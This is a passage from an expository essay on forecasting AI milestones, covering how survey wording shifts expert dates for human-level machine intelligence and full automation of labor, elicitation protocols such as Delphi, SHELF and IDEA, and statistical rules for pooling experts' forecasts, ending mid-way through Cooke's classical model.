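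The format of a question can greatly change people's probability estimates. Grace and colleagues cite a study in which college graduates' estimates of the existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on the question's format. The estimates were much lower when the question included examples of the odds of rare events. AI researchers might be somewhat less affected because they use probabilities in their work.

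### Tasks and occupations

The gap between HLMI and FAOL is larger and harder to excuse. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can presumably do every occupation, since an occupation consists of tasks. FAOL should therefore arrive no later than HLMI. The surveys have put it more than sixty years later every time:

| Aggregate forecast | 2016 survey | 2022 survey | 2023 survey |
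|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of HLMI | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
| 50% chance of HLMI | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| 10% chance of FAOL | 2036 | 2050 | 2037 |
| 50% chance of FAOL | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |

Grace and colleagues say they don't know the reason, but they list some candidates. Only the HLMI question tells respondents to assume that science continues "without major negative disruption", but this difference can't be the main explanation. If a disruption would rule out full automation altogether, and the two questions otherwise describe the same event, respondents would have to think a major disruption about 93% likely to lower a 30% chance within 20 years to 2%.

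Respondents may also have read FAOL as requiring employers to adopt the machines, although the question told them to ignore adoption, or they may have thought of physical work only when they read about occupations. There is some evidence against the second explanation. When the survey asked for an occupation that would be among the last to be automated, the most common category was computer and mathematical work, with 91 answers, followed by the sciences, with 77. If respondents had mainly doubted that robots could do physical work, plumbers and electricians would probably have topped the list.

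The order of the questions may matter more. Before respondents gave a date for FAOL, they had to give dates for automating the work of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then think of a job that would take longest to automate. The HLMI question had no such preparation, and people can more easily agree that machines will do "every task" in twenty years if they haven't just spent a minute thinking about surgery. If this is right, the FAOL answers are the more considered ones, though considering the hardest cases can also make people too cautious. A future survey could test the idea by asking half of the respondents about the four occupations before the HLMI question.

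### What to do with two answers

Grace and colleagues give the fixed-year and fixed-probability answers equal weight but report HLMI and FAOL separately. Adamczewski thinks they should combine those too, because readers will otherwise choose the date they like. He checked 20 articles that cited the 2023 results. Seven gave a date for HLMI or FAOL, of which six gave only HLMI and one gave both. His combined forecast gives full automation a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. It also uses the median of the experts' curves, whereas the survey's organisers use the mean.

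Combining the two dates is reasonable if both questions describe the same event and nobody can say which wording produces better forecasts. But their average is accurate only if one is too early and the other too late, and both may be wrong in the same direction. If respondents misread the FAOL question as being about adoption, including its date mixes in the answer to a different question. Anyone who quotes the survey should therefore give both dates, 2047 and 2116, even if a combined one follows. The 69-year gap between them shows how much the date can depend on wording alone.

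Some of the apparent disagreement among experts also comes from the wording of the questions. In Adamczewski's combined data, the middle half of the respondents' curves put the probability of full automation by 2048 between 1% and 60%. The respondents were not all answering the same question, so this range doesn't show how much they would disagree if they were. Adamczewski concedes that a purist might call expert opinion "undefined or unstable" instead of divided.

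Changes in the forecasts between surveys are easier to trust than the dates themselves, because the wording has stayed nearly the same and any bias it introduces was presumably present each time. Between 2022 and 2023 the HLMI date moved 13 years earlier and the FAOL date 48 years earlier. Even the respondents who got the fixed-year question in 2023 expected HLMI in 34 years, sooner than the combined 2022 forecast of 37 years. The 2023 survey drew on four more venues than the 2022 one, but its respondents from NeurIPS and ICML had very similar opinions to everyone else. AI Impacts described the 2024 results as "sooner than we thought".

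### Fitting a curve

To average the answers of people who gave dates with those of people who gave probabilities, an analyst first has to turn each person's three points into a full curve. Grace and colleagues again used the gamma distribution, whose cumulative curve is

$$F(t) = \frac{1}{\Gamma(k)} \int_0^{t/\theta} u^{k-1} e^{-u}\, du$$

where *t* is the number of years from now, *k* sets the shape of the curve, *θ* stretches it along the time axis, and Γ(*k*) is the constant that makes it end at 100%.

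A gamma curve has only two numbers to adjust, so it generally cannot fit three points exactly. Because *θ* stretches all the dates equally, the shape *k* alone determines the ratios between them. Suppose a respondent answers 5 years for 10% and 20 years for 50%. That ratio of four requires *k* to be about 1.5, so the curve reaches 90% between 52 and 53 years. This is a good fit if the respondent's answer for 90% is 50 years, like that of the median respondent on HLMI. But if they answer 150 years because they suspect that the last few tasks will be very hard, the curve fits badly, giving 99.95% at 150 years instead of 90%.

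The fitting program has to compromise between the points, and how it does so depends on its loss function, the formula for how bad a miss is. If *pᵢ* is the probability that the respondent gave for a date and *p̂ᵢ* is the curve's value there, the survey's analysts minimised the squared error:

$$L_{\text{squared}} = \sum_i (p_i - \hat p_i)^2$$

Adamczewski argues for log loss instead:

$$L_{\text{log}} = -\sum_i \big[\, p_i \ln \hat p_i + (1-p_i)\ln(1-\hat p_i) \,\big]$$

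Squared error penalizes a miss of ten percentage points equally everywhere on the curve. But a fit that moves an expert from 50% to 60% changes their opinion slightly, while one that moves them from 90% to 99.98% reduces their doubt from one in ten to one in five thousand. Both misses add about 0.01 to the squared error. Log loss penalizes the second about 26 times as much as the first, measured relative to a perfect fit's score.

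Adamczewski found one respondent who had given a 90% chance by 150 years but whose fitted curve gave 99.98%, even though it matched the other two points exactly. Squared error produced extremely poor fits for more than 15% of the respondents he examined, while log loss avoided fits that matched two points and badly missed the third. He also tried more flexible curves that pass through all three points, which seems the better choice when nobody has a reason to assume a gamma shape.

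But when Adamczewski averaged everyone's curves, neither change made much difference. Most of the gamma fits were already acceptable. Analysts can worry less about the choice of curve and more about the wording of the questions, which moves the date by decades.

### Respondents who think it may never happen

A fixed-probability question asks for a year, which a respondent who thinks the chance will never reach 90% cannot give. Müller and Bostrom included a "never" box, and 28 of their 170 respondents (16.5%) ticked it for the 90% date. They left those answers out of the averages, so the median date of 2075 describes only respondents who gave a date. If all the other respondents gave one, counting "never" as later than every year would have moved the median to about the 60th percentile of those dates, which is later than 2075.

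The AI Impacts survey had no box for "never", but some respondents typed "never" or "infinity" anyway. Grace and colleagues entered these answers as 100 million years and found that the exact figure made no difference to their analysis. It does distort the simple average of the raw answers, though. The mean wait for a 10% chance of FAOL is 508,000 years, and two such answers among the roughly 390 people who got the question would be enough to produce that.

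By the same arithmetic, only about 1% seem to have written "never" for the 90% date. At a 2006 conference, 123 participants were asked when machines would simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and 41% chose "never" from a list. The events and the people differed, and opinion has shifted since 2006, but people probably also choose "never" more readily when it is listed as an option.

A cleaner way is to ask first whether the event will happen and then when. The Forecasting Research Institute did this when it asked LEAP about AGI in spring 2026. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The median date of 2050 assumes that this happens, as do the 25% chance by 2039 and the 75% chance by 2065. It would be a mistake to report 2050 as the experts' median date for AGI, because it leaves out the 20% chance that no such majority forms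 this century. To include it, multiply:

$$P(\text{by year } t) = P(\text{before 2100}) \times P(\text{by year } t \mid \text{before 2100})$$

| By | If it happens before 2100 | Overall |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| End of 2099 | 100% | 80% |

The overall chance by 2050 is about 40%. The overall median date is the year when the middle column reaches 62.5% (0.5/0.8). That is halfway between 50% in 2050 and 75% in 2065, which puts the median in the middle of 2057. The superforecasters on the panel also gave 80%, with a conditional median of 2047, so their overall chance by 2047 is again about 40%.

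These results are only rough, because they multiply the medians of two separate questions, and the median expert on one may be a different person from the median expert on the other. Take three experts:

| Expert | Chance before 2100 | Chance by 2050 if it happens | Overall chance by 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 30% | 24% |
| B | 60% | 50% | 30% |
| C | 100% | 90% | 90% |

The median of the first column of answers is 80% and the median of the second is 50%, and multiplying them again gives 40%. But the median of the panelists' own overall chances is 30%. The institute could avoid this problem by multiplying each panelist's two answers before taking the median.

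### Delphi, SHELF and IDEA

An online survey can reach thousands of people, but no one can ask them what they meant or point out when an answer implies something absurd. Structured protocols use fewer experts, usually between five and a few dozen, so that researchers have a chance to catch such mistakes.

The oldest of these methods is Delphi, which Gruetzemacher and colleagues used with their forecasting specialists. Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed it in the 1950s. Experts answer privately in rounds. Between rounds, the organiser sends them a summary, often the median and the range of the middle half of answers, and anonymous reasons from people whose answers were far from the rest. The rounds continue until the answers stop changing much. Because nobody knows who said what, the others can judge a famous professor's guess only by its reasons,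 and people can change their minds without embarrassment.

In an early trial that Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer published in 1963, seven experts estimated how many atomic bombs it would take to cut American arms production by a given amount. Their answers ranged from 50 to 5,000 at first and from 167 to 360 after five rounds. Nobody knows whether the later answers were better. People may move towards the median because they have learned something or because they dislike being the odd one out, and the answers look the same either way.

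The statisticians Anthony O'Hagan and Jeremy Oakley designed SHELF, the Sheffield Elicitation Framework, to produce a single probability distribution from a group of experts working with a facilitator. For a breakthrough, the process would go roughly as follows. The experts read a shared file of evidence and practise on questions with known answers. Each then privately writes down the earliest and latest plausible dates, then a median date. To find the lower quartile, they suppose that the event comes before the median and choose the date that splits that period into two equally likely parts. They find the upper quartile in the same way, using the period after the median.

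The facilitator fits a curve to each expert's answers, shows all the curves to the group and asks the people who differ to explain why. The experts then try to agree on one curve that describes what a rational, impartial observer would believe after hearing the discussion. They can do this while still holding different opinions. Before they finish, the facilitator reads back some consequences of the curve, such as "this gives a 30% chance by 2043", and asks whether the experts accept them. An event that may never happen needs a separate first question about whether it will happen, as in LEAP.

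The feedback step could help resolve the inconsistent survey answers. A facilitator could tell a respondent who gives a 50% chance within 20 years what that implies for 10 and 40 years, and the respondent could then revise whichever number seems less believable. The facilitator could also ask the same person about both high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labor (FAOL), and ask why they expect the second decades later.

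The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) falls between the other two. Each expert first researches the question and answers it alone. For a date, they give the earliest plausible year, the latest plausible year, a best guess, and then their confidence that the true date falls within that range. Asking for the extremes first should keep experts from settling on a best guess and adding a token margin around it.

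Because one expert may give a 50% range and another a 90% range, the organisers stretch or shrink each range to a common level. With *B* as the best guess, *L* as the lower limit, *C* as the expert's stated confidence and *S* as the common level, the new lower limit is

$$L' = B - (B - L)\,\frac{S}{C}$$

and the upper limit works the same way. If an expert gives 2032 to 2060 with a best guess of 2040 and 50% confidence, the 80% range runs from about 2027 to 2072. The rule is crude, and for an expert with a near date and low confidence it can produce a lower limit that has already passed.

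The experts then see one another's answers under code names and discuss them, in person or online. The facilitator uses the discussion to bring out evidence and find people who have understood the question differently, but doesn't push for agreement. Each expert then makes a second private estimate, and the organisers average these. Unlike SHELF, IDEA leaves any remaining disagreement visible in the final answers.

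### Evidence on accuracy

Delphi has the longest experimental record. Gene Rowe and George Wright reviewed it in *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool* (1999). In twelve studies, Delphi groups were more accurate than a simple average of estimates from people who had never interacted. They were less accurate in two studies and about equal in two. Compared with ordinary discussion groups, they did better in five comparisons, worse in one and equally well in two. That is a respectable record, but many of the experiments used students answering questions whose answers the researchers could look up.

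IDEA has done well in a test on real future events. *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* (Victoria Hemming and colleagues, 2018) describes how 76 people, randomly divided into eight groups, forecast 14 measurements on the Great Barrier Reef. The groups' averages were almost always more accurate than individuals' estimates, and second estimates were more accurate than first ones. Much of that gain comes from averaging, which an ordinary survey also provides. The discussion helped partly by clearing up ambiguous wording, which is probably the most useful thing a protocol can do on a subject like AGI.

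Less is known about SHELF's accuracy. People often use it to estimate quantities that nobody will measure for years, such as the long-term effect of a new drug. The group also produces a single agreed curve, so there is seldom anything to compare it with.

The tests of Delphi and IDEA also mostly concern quantities for which people have some data, with answers available at once or within months. Experts forecasting a breakthrough that may be decades away have no such data or early answers, and two days of discussion can make their forecasts more consistent without making them more accurate. Still, consistency would be useful for HLMI and FAOL, where the survey answers are 69 years apart. A sensible compromise would be to keep the large survey, invite fifty randomly chosen respondents to a workshop to compare their dates, and see which dates they still believe afterward.

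## Combining many experts' dates into one forecast

Even after a workshop, experts' curves usually differ, but planners want a single curve. Some argue that analysts shouldn't merge the curves at all. Analysts who do merge them can choose among several rules, and the choice can move the median date by decades.

Suppose expert A gives a conjecture a constant hazard rate of 10% a year and expert B gives it 1%. With a hazard rate *h* that acts continuously, the chance of a proof within *t* years is

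$$F(t) = 1 - e^{-ht}$$

so A's median wait is 7 years and B's is 69. An analyst who averages the two hazard rates gets 5.5% a year and a median wait of 13 years. Averaging the two probabilities for each year, the linear pool, gives 18 years. The geometric mean of the two medians (the square root of their product) is 22 years, and their ordinary average is 38. Each of these is a reasonable-sounding way to split the difference.

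The whole curves differ as well:

| Years from now | Expert A | Expert B | Averaged hazards | Linear pool | Geometric mean of odds | Quantile averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 39% | 5% | 24% | 22% | 15% | 9% |
| 10 | 63% | 10% | 42% | 36% | 30% | 17% |
| 18 | 83% | 16% | 63% | 50% | 50% | 28% |
| 30 | 95% | 26% | 81% | 60% | 72% | 42% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 63% | 99.6% | 82% | 99.5% | 84% |

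### Averaging the probabilities

The linear pool is the rule that Grace and colleagues used for the AI surveys. For *n* experts it is

$$F(t) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} F_i(t)$$

The online essay *Average probabilities, not log odds* gives the clearest reason for averaging the experts' probabilities. Suppose A thinks existing methods are enough to prove the conjecture and puts the chance of a proof within ten years at 63%, while B thinks the proof needs an idea nobody has had and puts it at 10%. If one of them is right and the analyst has no idea which, the chance is the average of the two, or about 36%.

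The same reasoning shows why averaging the hazard rates is a mistake. The average is a constant hazard of 5.5%, which neither expert believes. The linear pool's hazard also starts at 5.5%, but it falls to 2.5% by year 18, because a conjecture still open by then is probably the hard kind that B described.

Because the Brier score squares the error, the linear pool's score is never worse than the average of the experts' scores. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) makes this point about repeated forecasts by an AI system. If a proof arrives within ten years, A's ten-year forecast scores 0.135 and B's 0.819, an average of 0.477, while the pool scores 0.405. If no proof arrives, the experts average 0.204 and the pool scores 0.132. The better expert beats the pool in both cases, but nobody knows beforehand which expert that will be.

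The main complaint against averaging the experts' curves is that the resulting forecasts are too vague. When every expert is calibrated, the average is generally too wide. *Angular Combining of Forecasts of Probability Distributions* (Taylor and Meng, 2023) traces this result through several earlier papers. Much of the work on other rules is an attempt to correct this excess width.

### Averaging the odds

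The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, so 75% is odds of 3. The geometric mean of odds multiplies the experts' odds and takes the *n*th root:

$$\frac{F(t)}{1-F(t)} = \left(\prod_{i=1}^{n} \frac{F_i(t)}{1-F_i(t)}\right)^{1/n}$$

Taking the geometric mean of the odds is equivalent to averaging their logarithms. At ten years, A's odds are 1.72 and B's are 0.105. The square root of their product is 0.425, which corresponds to a probability of 30%.

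With two experts, this rule and the linear pool always give the same median date. The rule gives 50% when B's odds are the reciprocal of A's, which happens when their probabilities add up to 100%. The linear pool then gives 50% too, because it averages the probabilities. In the example this happens after 18 years, when A is at about 83.5% and B at 16.5%. With more than two experts, the methods need not agree. If three experts say 98%, 26% and 26%, the average is exactly 50%, but the geometric mean of their odds corresponds to 65%.

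Away from the median, the geometric mean of odds is pulled towards whichever expert is closer to certainty. That is B before year 18 and A afterwards, so the combined curve lies below the linear pool at first and above it later. B thinks there is a 37% chance that the conjecture will still be open after a century. The linear pool gives 18%, but the geometric mean of odds gives only 0.5%, because A's curve by then implies odds of 22,000 to 1 in favour of a proof. However, A only said "10% a year" and may never have thought about the next century.

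The argument for the geometric mean of odds is that it gives the same result whether the analyst pools the forecasts before or after the experts update on new evidence. Suppose two experts put an event at 1% and 10%, and then both learn something that triples the odds. The geometric mean of odds gives 9.1% in either order. The linear pool gives 14.9% if the analyst pools first and 14.0% if the experts update first. Statisticians call a rule externally Bayesian if the order makes no difference, and Cooke (2022), in *Averaging quantiles, variance shrinkage, and overconfidence*, lists this property among the reasons people have given for geometric averaging. Defenders of the linear pool can reply that the evidence should also change how much the analyst trusts each expert, so the comparison should not use equal weights both before and after.

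The odds rule can also be inconsistent, because the probabilities it produces may not add up to 100%. *Average probabilities, not log odds* describes three experts and three events, exactly one of which must happen. Each expert gives 50% to a different event and 25% to each of the other two. By symmetry, each event should get one third, but the odds rule gives each 32.5%, for a total of 97.5%.

Applying the rule to cumulative curves produces a valid curve, since the combined probability never falls over time. But the answer still depends on how the analyst asks the question. The combined curve gives a 14.4% chance (29.8% minus 15.4%) of a proof between years 5 and 10. If the analyst instead asks A and B directly about that period and pools the odds of their answers, the result is 11.0%. The linear pool gives 14.3% either way.

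### Extreme answers

Most of the argument between supporters of the two rules is about experts who give very high or very low probabilities. Take a forecast of 10% from one expert, and vary the other:

| Forecasts | Linear pool | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| 1% and 10% | 5.5% | 3.2% |
| 0.1% and 10% | 5.05% | 1.0% |

The second expert's probability has fallen tenfold, but the linear pool has barely changed. Adamczewski, who used this example in his reanalysis of the 2023 survey, finds the sensitivity of the odds rule attractive in theory. If someone who knows the field well says 0.1% rather than 1%, there is presumably a reason, and a good rule should reflect it.

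But the 0.1% could also come from overconfidence. Averaging probabilities limits how much one bad forecaster can distort the result, because every probability is between 0 and 100%. Log odds have no limits, so a single careless answer can shift the average by any amount. *Average probabilities, not log odds* adds that decisions depend on probabilities, not their logarithms. When one expert says 1% or 3% and the other says something tiny, someone deciding whether to prepare should mostly care whether the first expert is right.

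Readers of that essay replied with a case where the linear pool seems to give an unreasonable answer. Nine people put the chance of winning a lottery at one in 100 million, and a tenth says one in ten. The linear pool averages these to about one in 100, which would make the ticket a very good buy. The geometric mean of odds gives about one in 20 million.

Another reader gave the opposite example. Ten people estimate how likely they are to catch, within a year, a virus that contains a certain genetic sequence. Nine look at the length of the sequence and say one in 100 million. The tenth looks it up, finds that every known variant of the virus behind Covid contains it, and says one in ten. The numbers are the same as in the lottery, but now the average is much closer to the truth. No formula that uses only the numbers can get both cases right. An analyst combining forecasts of a breakthrough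 therefore has to ask whether the people with extreme answers know something the others don't. It's doubtful that anyone knows enough about the far future of AI to justify 0.1%.

Answers of exactly 0% or 100% are worse, because a single one can override all the others under the odds rule. An answer of 0% means odds of 0, which makes the product 0 and the combined forecast 0%. An answer of 100% means infinite odds and makes the forecast 100%. If one expert says 0% and another says 100%, the product is undefined and the rule gives no forecast.

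This problem arises in practice. The survey's median ten-year probability for the full automation of labor (FAOL) was 0%, and over a quarter of respondents gave a 100% chance that machines could do a retail salesperson's job by 2073. Even where nobody entered 0% or 100%, Adamczewski found that many fitted curves came so close to one of these values that they were numerically indistinguishable from it in the software. Computers also store numbers near 0 more precisely than numbers near 1, so a very high probability gets rounded to 100% when an equally extreme low one does not get rounded to 0%.

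One way around this is to winsorize the answers, replacing everything beyond some limit with the limit itself. Adamczewski tried several limits and found that the choice greatly affected the results, so he did not use the method for his main forecast. He found that the linear pool roughly matches the geometric mean of odds when every answer below 10% becomes 10% and every answer above 90% becomes 90%. He thinks this discards a lot of information, given that the survey itself asked for 10% and 90% dates.

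### Taking the middle answer

The median ignores how extreme an answer is and counts only how many experts are on each side of it:

$$F(t) = \text{median}\,\{F_1(t), \ldots, F_n(t)\}$$

With only A and B, there is no middle expert. The usual convention of averaging the two middle values gives the linear pool again, or the 38-year answer if the analyst takes the median of dates. If we add an expert C with a hazard rate of 3% a year, C's curve lies between the other two at every date, so it becomes the combined forecast, with a median wait of 23 years. That forecast stays the same if A switches from 10% to 50% a year.

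That makes the median hard to manipulate and keeps an occasional answer of "a million years" from distorting it. But the median can be unstable when opinion is split. If 51 experts say 5% and 49 say 95%, the median is 5%. If two of the 51 switch to 95%, the median jumps to 95%, while the linear pool moves only from 49% to 51%.

Adamczewski combined the 2023 survey's answers using the median instead of the mean and found the same pattern for every event he examined. The median curve starts below the mean curve and later rises above it, so it puts less probability on early dates and more on the years in the middle. For FAOL in 2040 and 2060, a large majority of respondents gave very low probabilities, and a minority who gave high ones pulled the mean well above the median. For 2080 and 2100, responses clustered near 0% and near 100%. For 2500, most respondents were nearly certain that FAOL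 would have happened, but the remaining doubters lowered the mean.

The mean forecast for full automation of labor (FAOL) reached 20% in 2051 but did not reach 80% until 2843. For high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), it reached 20% in 2031 and 80% in 2110. Adamczewski's combined forecast reaches 80% in 2103, earlier than either. Merging the two questions can't explain the earlier date, because a mean of both sets of answers would have reached 80% between 2110 and 2843. The earlier date must therefore come mostly from using the median.

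Even so, Adamczewski had "very low" confidence that the median was an improvement, though he thought its effect on the numbers was high. He called the linear pool a reasonable option and said he chose the median only because it gives the same curve whether the analyst takes the middle probability for each year or the middle year for each probability. He suspected this was a theorem but had no proof. Hora and colleagues (2013) had already shown in *Median Aggregation of Distribution Functions* that it holds under certain conditions. They also found that the median is better calibrated than the mean when the experts are independent and well calibrated.

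His low confidence seems right. The agreement between the two medians doesn't make the forecast more accurate, and nobody can assume that the survey's respondents are independent or calibrated. Using the median also distorts the curve most in its early years, where it drops the minority who expect the event soon. Those years matter most to anyone who has to build a safeguard in time.

### Averaging the dates

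Instead of asking how likely each expert thinks the event is by 2050, an analyst can ask when each expert thinks it will be 50% likely, and average the years. Quantile averaging does this for every probability *α*:

$$F^{-1}(\alpha) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} F_i^{-1}(\alpha)$$

where *F*⁻¹(*α*) is the date by which the event has probability *α*. Taylor and Meng call this horizontal averaging, because on a graph of the cumulative curves it averages sideways, while the linear pool averages vertically. For A and B it gives another constant hazard, of 1.8% a year, and a median wait of 38 years.

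*Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?* (Lichtendahl and colleagues, 2013) proved that the two averages always have the same mean, but that quantile averaging gives a narrower distribution. In the example, both give a mean wait of 55 years, but the standard deviation is 84 years for the linear pool and 55 for quantile averaging. The medians are still 20 years apart, because the linear pool combines a good chance of a proof soon with a long tail of late dates.

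Quantile averaging gives a narrower forecast than the linear pool, which is an advantage if the linear pool is too wide. Lichtendahl and colleagues tested both methods on professional economists' forecasts of US growth and inflation. Quantile averaging did better, even in the cases where the linear pool was already overconfident.

Cooke replies that quantile averaging ignores how far apart the experts are. It averages their central dates and, roughly, the widths of their ranges. If one expert expects a breakthrough in 2030 and another expects it in 2090, each give or take three years, the quantile average is 2060, also give or take three years. That range is as narrow as either expert's, but it centers on a date that both consider practically impossible. The linear pool would put half of the probability around 2030 and half around 2090.

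He tested the rules on 49 studies in which 530 experts had also answered questions from their own fields with known answers. A standard statistical test at the 5% level rejected the quantile averages as inaccurate in 28 of the studies, and the equally weighted linear pool in only 2. The quantile averages gave much narrower ranges, but the true value fell outside those ranges too often.

Other comparisons have had mixed results. Taylor and Meng cite two studies of electricity prices that favoured the linear pool, another that favoured quantile averaging, and one of wave heights in which the two methods performed about equally well. They propose averaging along a slanted line, between the linear pool's vertical averaging and quantile averaging's horizontal averaging, using past results to set the angle.

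Economists probably agree much more about next year's inflation than AI researchers do about HLMI. When experts' central estimates are close together, ignoring the distance between them does little harm. Their estimates of when a breakthrough will come are often far apart, so Cooke's results look like the better guide.

Quantile averaging also works poorly when an expert thinks the event is extremely far off or may never happen. A third expert who puts the hazard at one in a million a year has a median wait of about 693,000 years. Averaging that with A's 7 and B's 69 gives a combined median of 231,000 years, while the linear pool of the same three experts has a median of 70. If an expert gives a 20% chance that the event never happens, the combined date for every probability above 80% is infinite. Adamczewski found the average of the survey's dates unusable for this reason, and the geometric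 mean of the dates had similar problems.

### Pushing the forecast away from 50%

Every rule so far gives a probability between the experts' lowest and highest, but the right answer sometimes lies outside that range. Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar (2014), in *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity*, imagine a basket with one fair coin and one coin that has heads on both sides. Someone flips a coin picked at random, and it comes up heads. The chance that it is the two-headed coin is now 2/3. If two forecasters both saw that flip, each will say 2/3, and so should anyone who combines their forecasts. But if each saw a different flip of the coin, and both flips came up heads, each will still say 2/3, while the combined forecast should be 4/5.

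To extremize a forecast is to push it towards 0 or 100% to make up for this. The usual formula, for a combined probability *p*, is

$$p' = \frac{p^a}{p^a + (1-p)^a}$$

which raises the odds to the power *a*. With *a* = 2.5, a forecast of 60% becomes 73%, and one of 50% stays where it is.

Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*, explain why averaged forecasts tend to be too close to 50%. First, the probability scale stops at 0% and 100%. If the best estimate is 99%, an expert's random error can raise it by at most one point but can lower it by far more, so the average of many such estimates falls below 99%. The median doesn't have this problem. Second, experts who know they are missing some of the evidence give less extreme forecasts, saying 60% where they might have said 80%. That is sensible for each of them, but if they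 are missing different evidence, the group knows more than any member, and both its average and its median are too cautious.

Extremizing has worked well on questions about world politics. In *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model*, Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014) tested an extremized version of the odds rule on forecasts by more than 1,300 experts, and it beat several widely used methods. Baron and colleagues warn that extremizing doesn't always help. In some of their later data the best value of *a* was below 1, presumably because the forecasts were much too extreme to begin with.

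The formula can go badly wrong when applied to date distributions. If the analyst applies *a* = 2.5 to the geometric mean of A's and B's odds, the median stays at 18 years, because the formula leaves a probability of 50% unchanged. But the probability of a proof within five years falls from 15% to 1.4%, which is lower than either expert's forecast, and the probability within 30 years rises from 72% to 91%. The analyst is now about 90% sure that the proof will come between years 5 and 30, based on two experts whose hazard rates differ by a factor of ten.

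The trouble is that 50% is a poor neutral point for an event that rarely happens within five years. Satopää and Ungar (2015), in *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts*, argue that any average of differing forecasts is suboptimal and needs extremizing, but that the push should be away from the event's long-run average and not from 50%. The theory of independent evidence leads to the same conclusion. If *o*₀ is the odds before anyone has seen any evidence and *oᵢ* is expert *i*'s odds, the combined odds are

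$$o = o_0 \prod_{i=1}^{n} \frac{o_i}{o_0}$$

*Prior-Agnostic Robust Forecast Aggregation* (2026) derives this rule, in logarithms, for two experts whose evidence is independent once the outcome is given. *Average probabilities, not log odds* shows how much the combined forecast depends on the experts' starting probability. If two experts both say 25% after starting from 50%, each has found evidence against the event, and the combined forecast is 10%. If they started from 10%, each has found evidence for it, and the combined forecast is 50%.

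The same happens with A and B. If their ten-year forecasts of 63% and 10% rest on independent evidence, the combined forecast is 15% with a starting probability of 50%, and 77% with a starting probability of 5%. Anyone who wants to extremize therefore needs a separate estimate of the base rate for breakthroughs of this kind.

### Shared evidence and different models

All of this assumed that the experts' evidence is independent, and for researchers in one field it clearly isn't. They read the same papers, try the same AI systems and hear each other's opinions at conferences. Robert Clemen and Robert Winkler worked out in 1985 what this costs. If every expert's estimate is the truth plus a normally distributed error of the same typical size, and each pair of errors has correlation *ρ*, then *n* experts are worth only

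$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. However many experts there are, this can never exceed 1/*ρ*. The 2023 survey has 1,714 people's dates for HLMI. If their errors had a correlation of just 0.2, they would carry about as much information as five independent experts. A huge sample pins down what researchers think on average, but it does much less to show whether they are right.

AI forecasters show something similar. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (Peng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) combined language models' forecasts using weights learned from earlier questions. In 11 of 16 comparisons, at least one pair of weaker models did better than the strongest single model. Adding more models did not consistently help.

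Overlapping evidence weakens the case for extremizing. In the coin example, the push from 2/3 to 4/5 is right only when the forecasters saw different flips, and we can't tell from the two forecasts alone whether they did. Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar prove that a slight push is more likely to help than to hurt in nearly all cases, but their proof assumes calibrated forecasters and an event with a prior probability of 50%. Nobody knows whether experts are calibrated about breakthroughs decades away.

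One way to justify averaging log odds is to suppose that there is a true probability and that each expert perceives its log odds with some random error. Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar find this hard to believe, since it treats experts as people who apply the same procedure to the same data and make small mistakes. A reader of *Average probabilities, not log odds* made a more plausible case for the rule with a simulation in which every expert watches the same process unfold but stops at a different moment, and the analyst doesn't know who stopped last. Forecasts tend to become more extreme as the outcome gets closer, so the extreme ones deserve more weight, and averaging log odds did better than averaging probabilities. The experts' evidence overlapped as much as possible, so there was no reason to extremize.

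A and B don't fit that simulation, because neither has seen more of the same news than the other. They may have read the same papers and disagree about whether current methods are enough. Multiplying their odds as if each had separate evidence would count those papers twice, and averaging their dates would describe a third theory that neither of them holds. The linear pool keeps both theories and gives each half the weight, which fairly describes the view of an analyst who can't choose between them. Despite its vagueness, it is the best default when experts disagree because they hold different models, as they mostly seem to about AI.

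Clemen and Winkler's 1999 review of the field also found that simple averages usually do about as well as more complicated rules. Those rules need settings, such as the power *a* or Taylor and Meng's angle, which analysts normally estimate from many similar questions with known answers. Forecasters of elections and inflation have such a record, but an analyst forecasting a single breakthrough would have to guess the settings.

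## Deciding whose forecast to trust before the event

An equal-weight average counts a careless expert's forecast as much as a careful one's. Most analysts would rather give more weight to the experts who forecast well, but they can't judge forecasts of a breakthrough until it happens, when the forecasts are no longer needed. Analysts therefore have to test the experts on other questions, or reward them by a rule that doesn't depend on the outcome.

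### Cooke's classical model

Roger Cooke, the critic of quantile averaging, developed the best-known test in the 1980s and calls it the classical model. Each expert answers the client's question and roughly ten seed questions from the expert's own field, whose answers the analyst knows or soon will. For each question, the expert gives three values, which the true answer should fall below with probabilities of 5%, 50% and 95%. The three values create four intervals, which should contain the true answer with probabilities *p* = (0.05, 0.45, 0.45, 0.05).

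Cooke (2016), in *Supplementary Online Material for Cross Validation of Classical Model*, gives the formulas. If *sᵢ* is the share of the *N* true answers that landed in interval *i*, the expert's calibration score is

$$C = P\left(\chi^2_3 \ge 2N \sum_{i=1}^{4} s_i \ln \frac{s_i}{p_i}\right)$$

where χ²₃ is a chi-square variable with three degrees of freedom. The score is roughly the chance that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly through bad luck, so it is close to 1 for a good record and close to 0 for a terrible one.

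An expert could score well by giving enormous ranges, so Cooke also measures how much the ranges narrow things down. The analyst sets a background range for each question, slightly wider than all the experts' answers and the truth. If *rᵢ* is the share of that range lying in the expert's interval *i*, the information score *K* is the average over all questions of

$$\sum_{i=1}^{4} p_i \ln \frac{p_i}{r_i}$$

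(This is the version for a background that treats all values in the range as equally likely.) The expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores, unless calibration is below a cutoff *α*:

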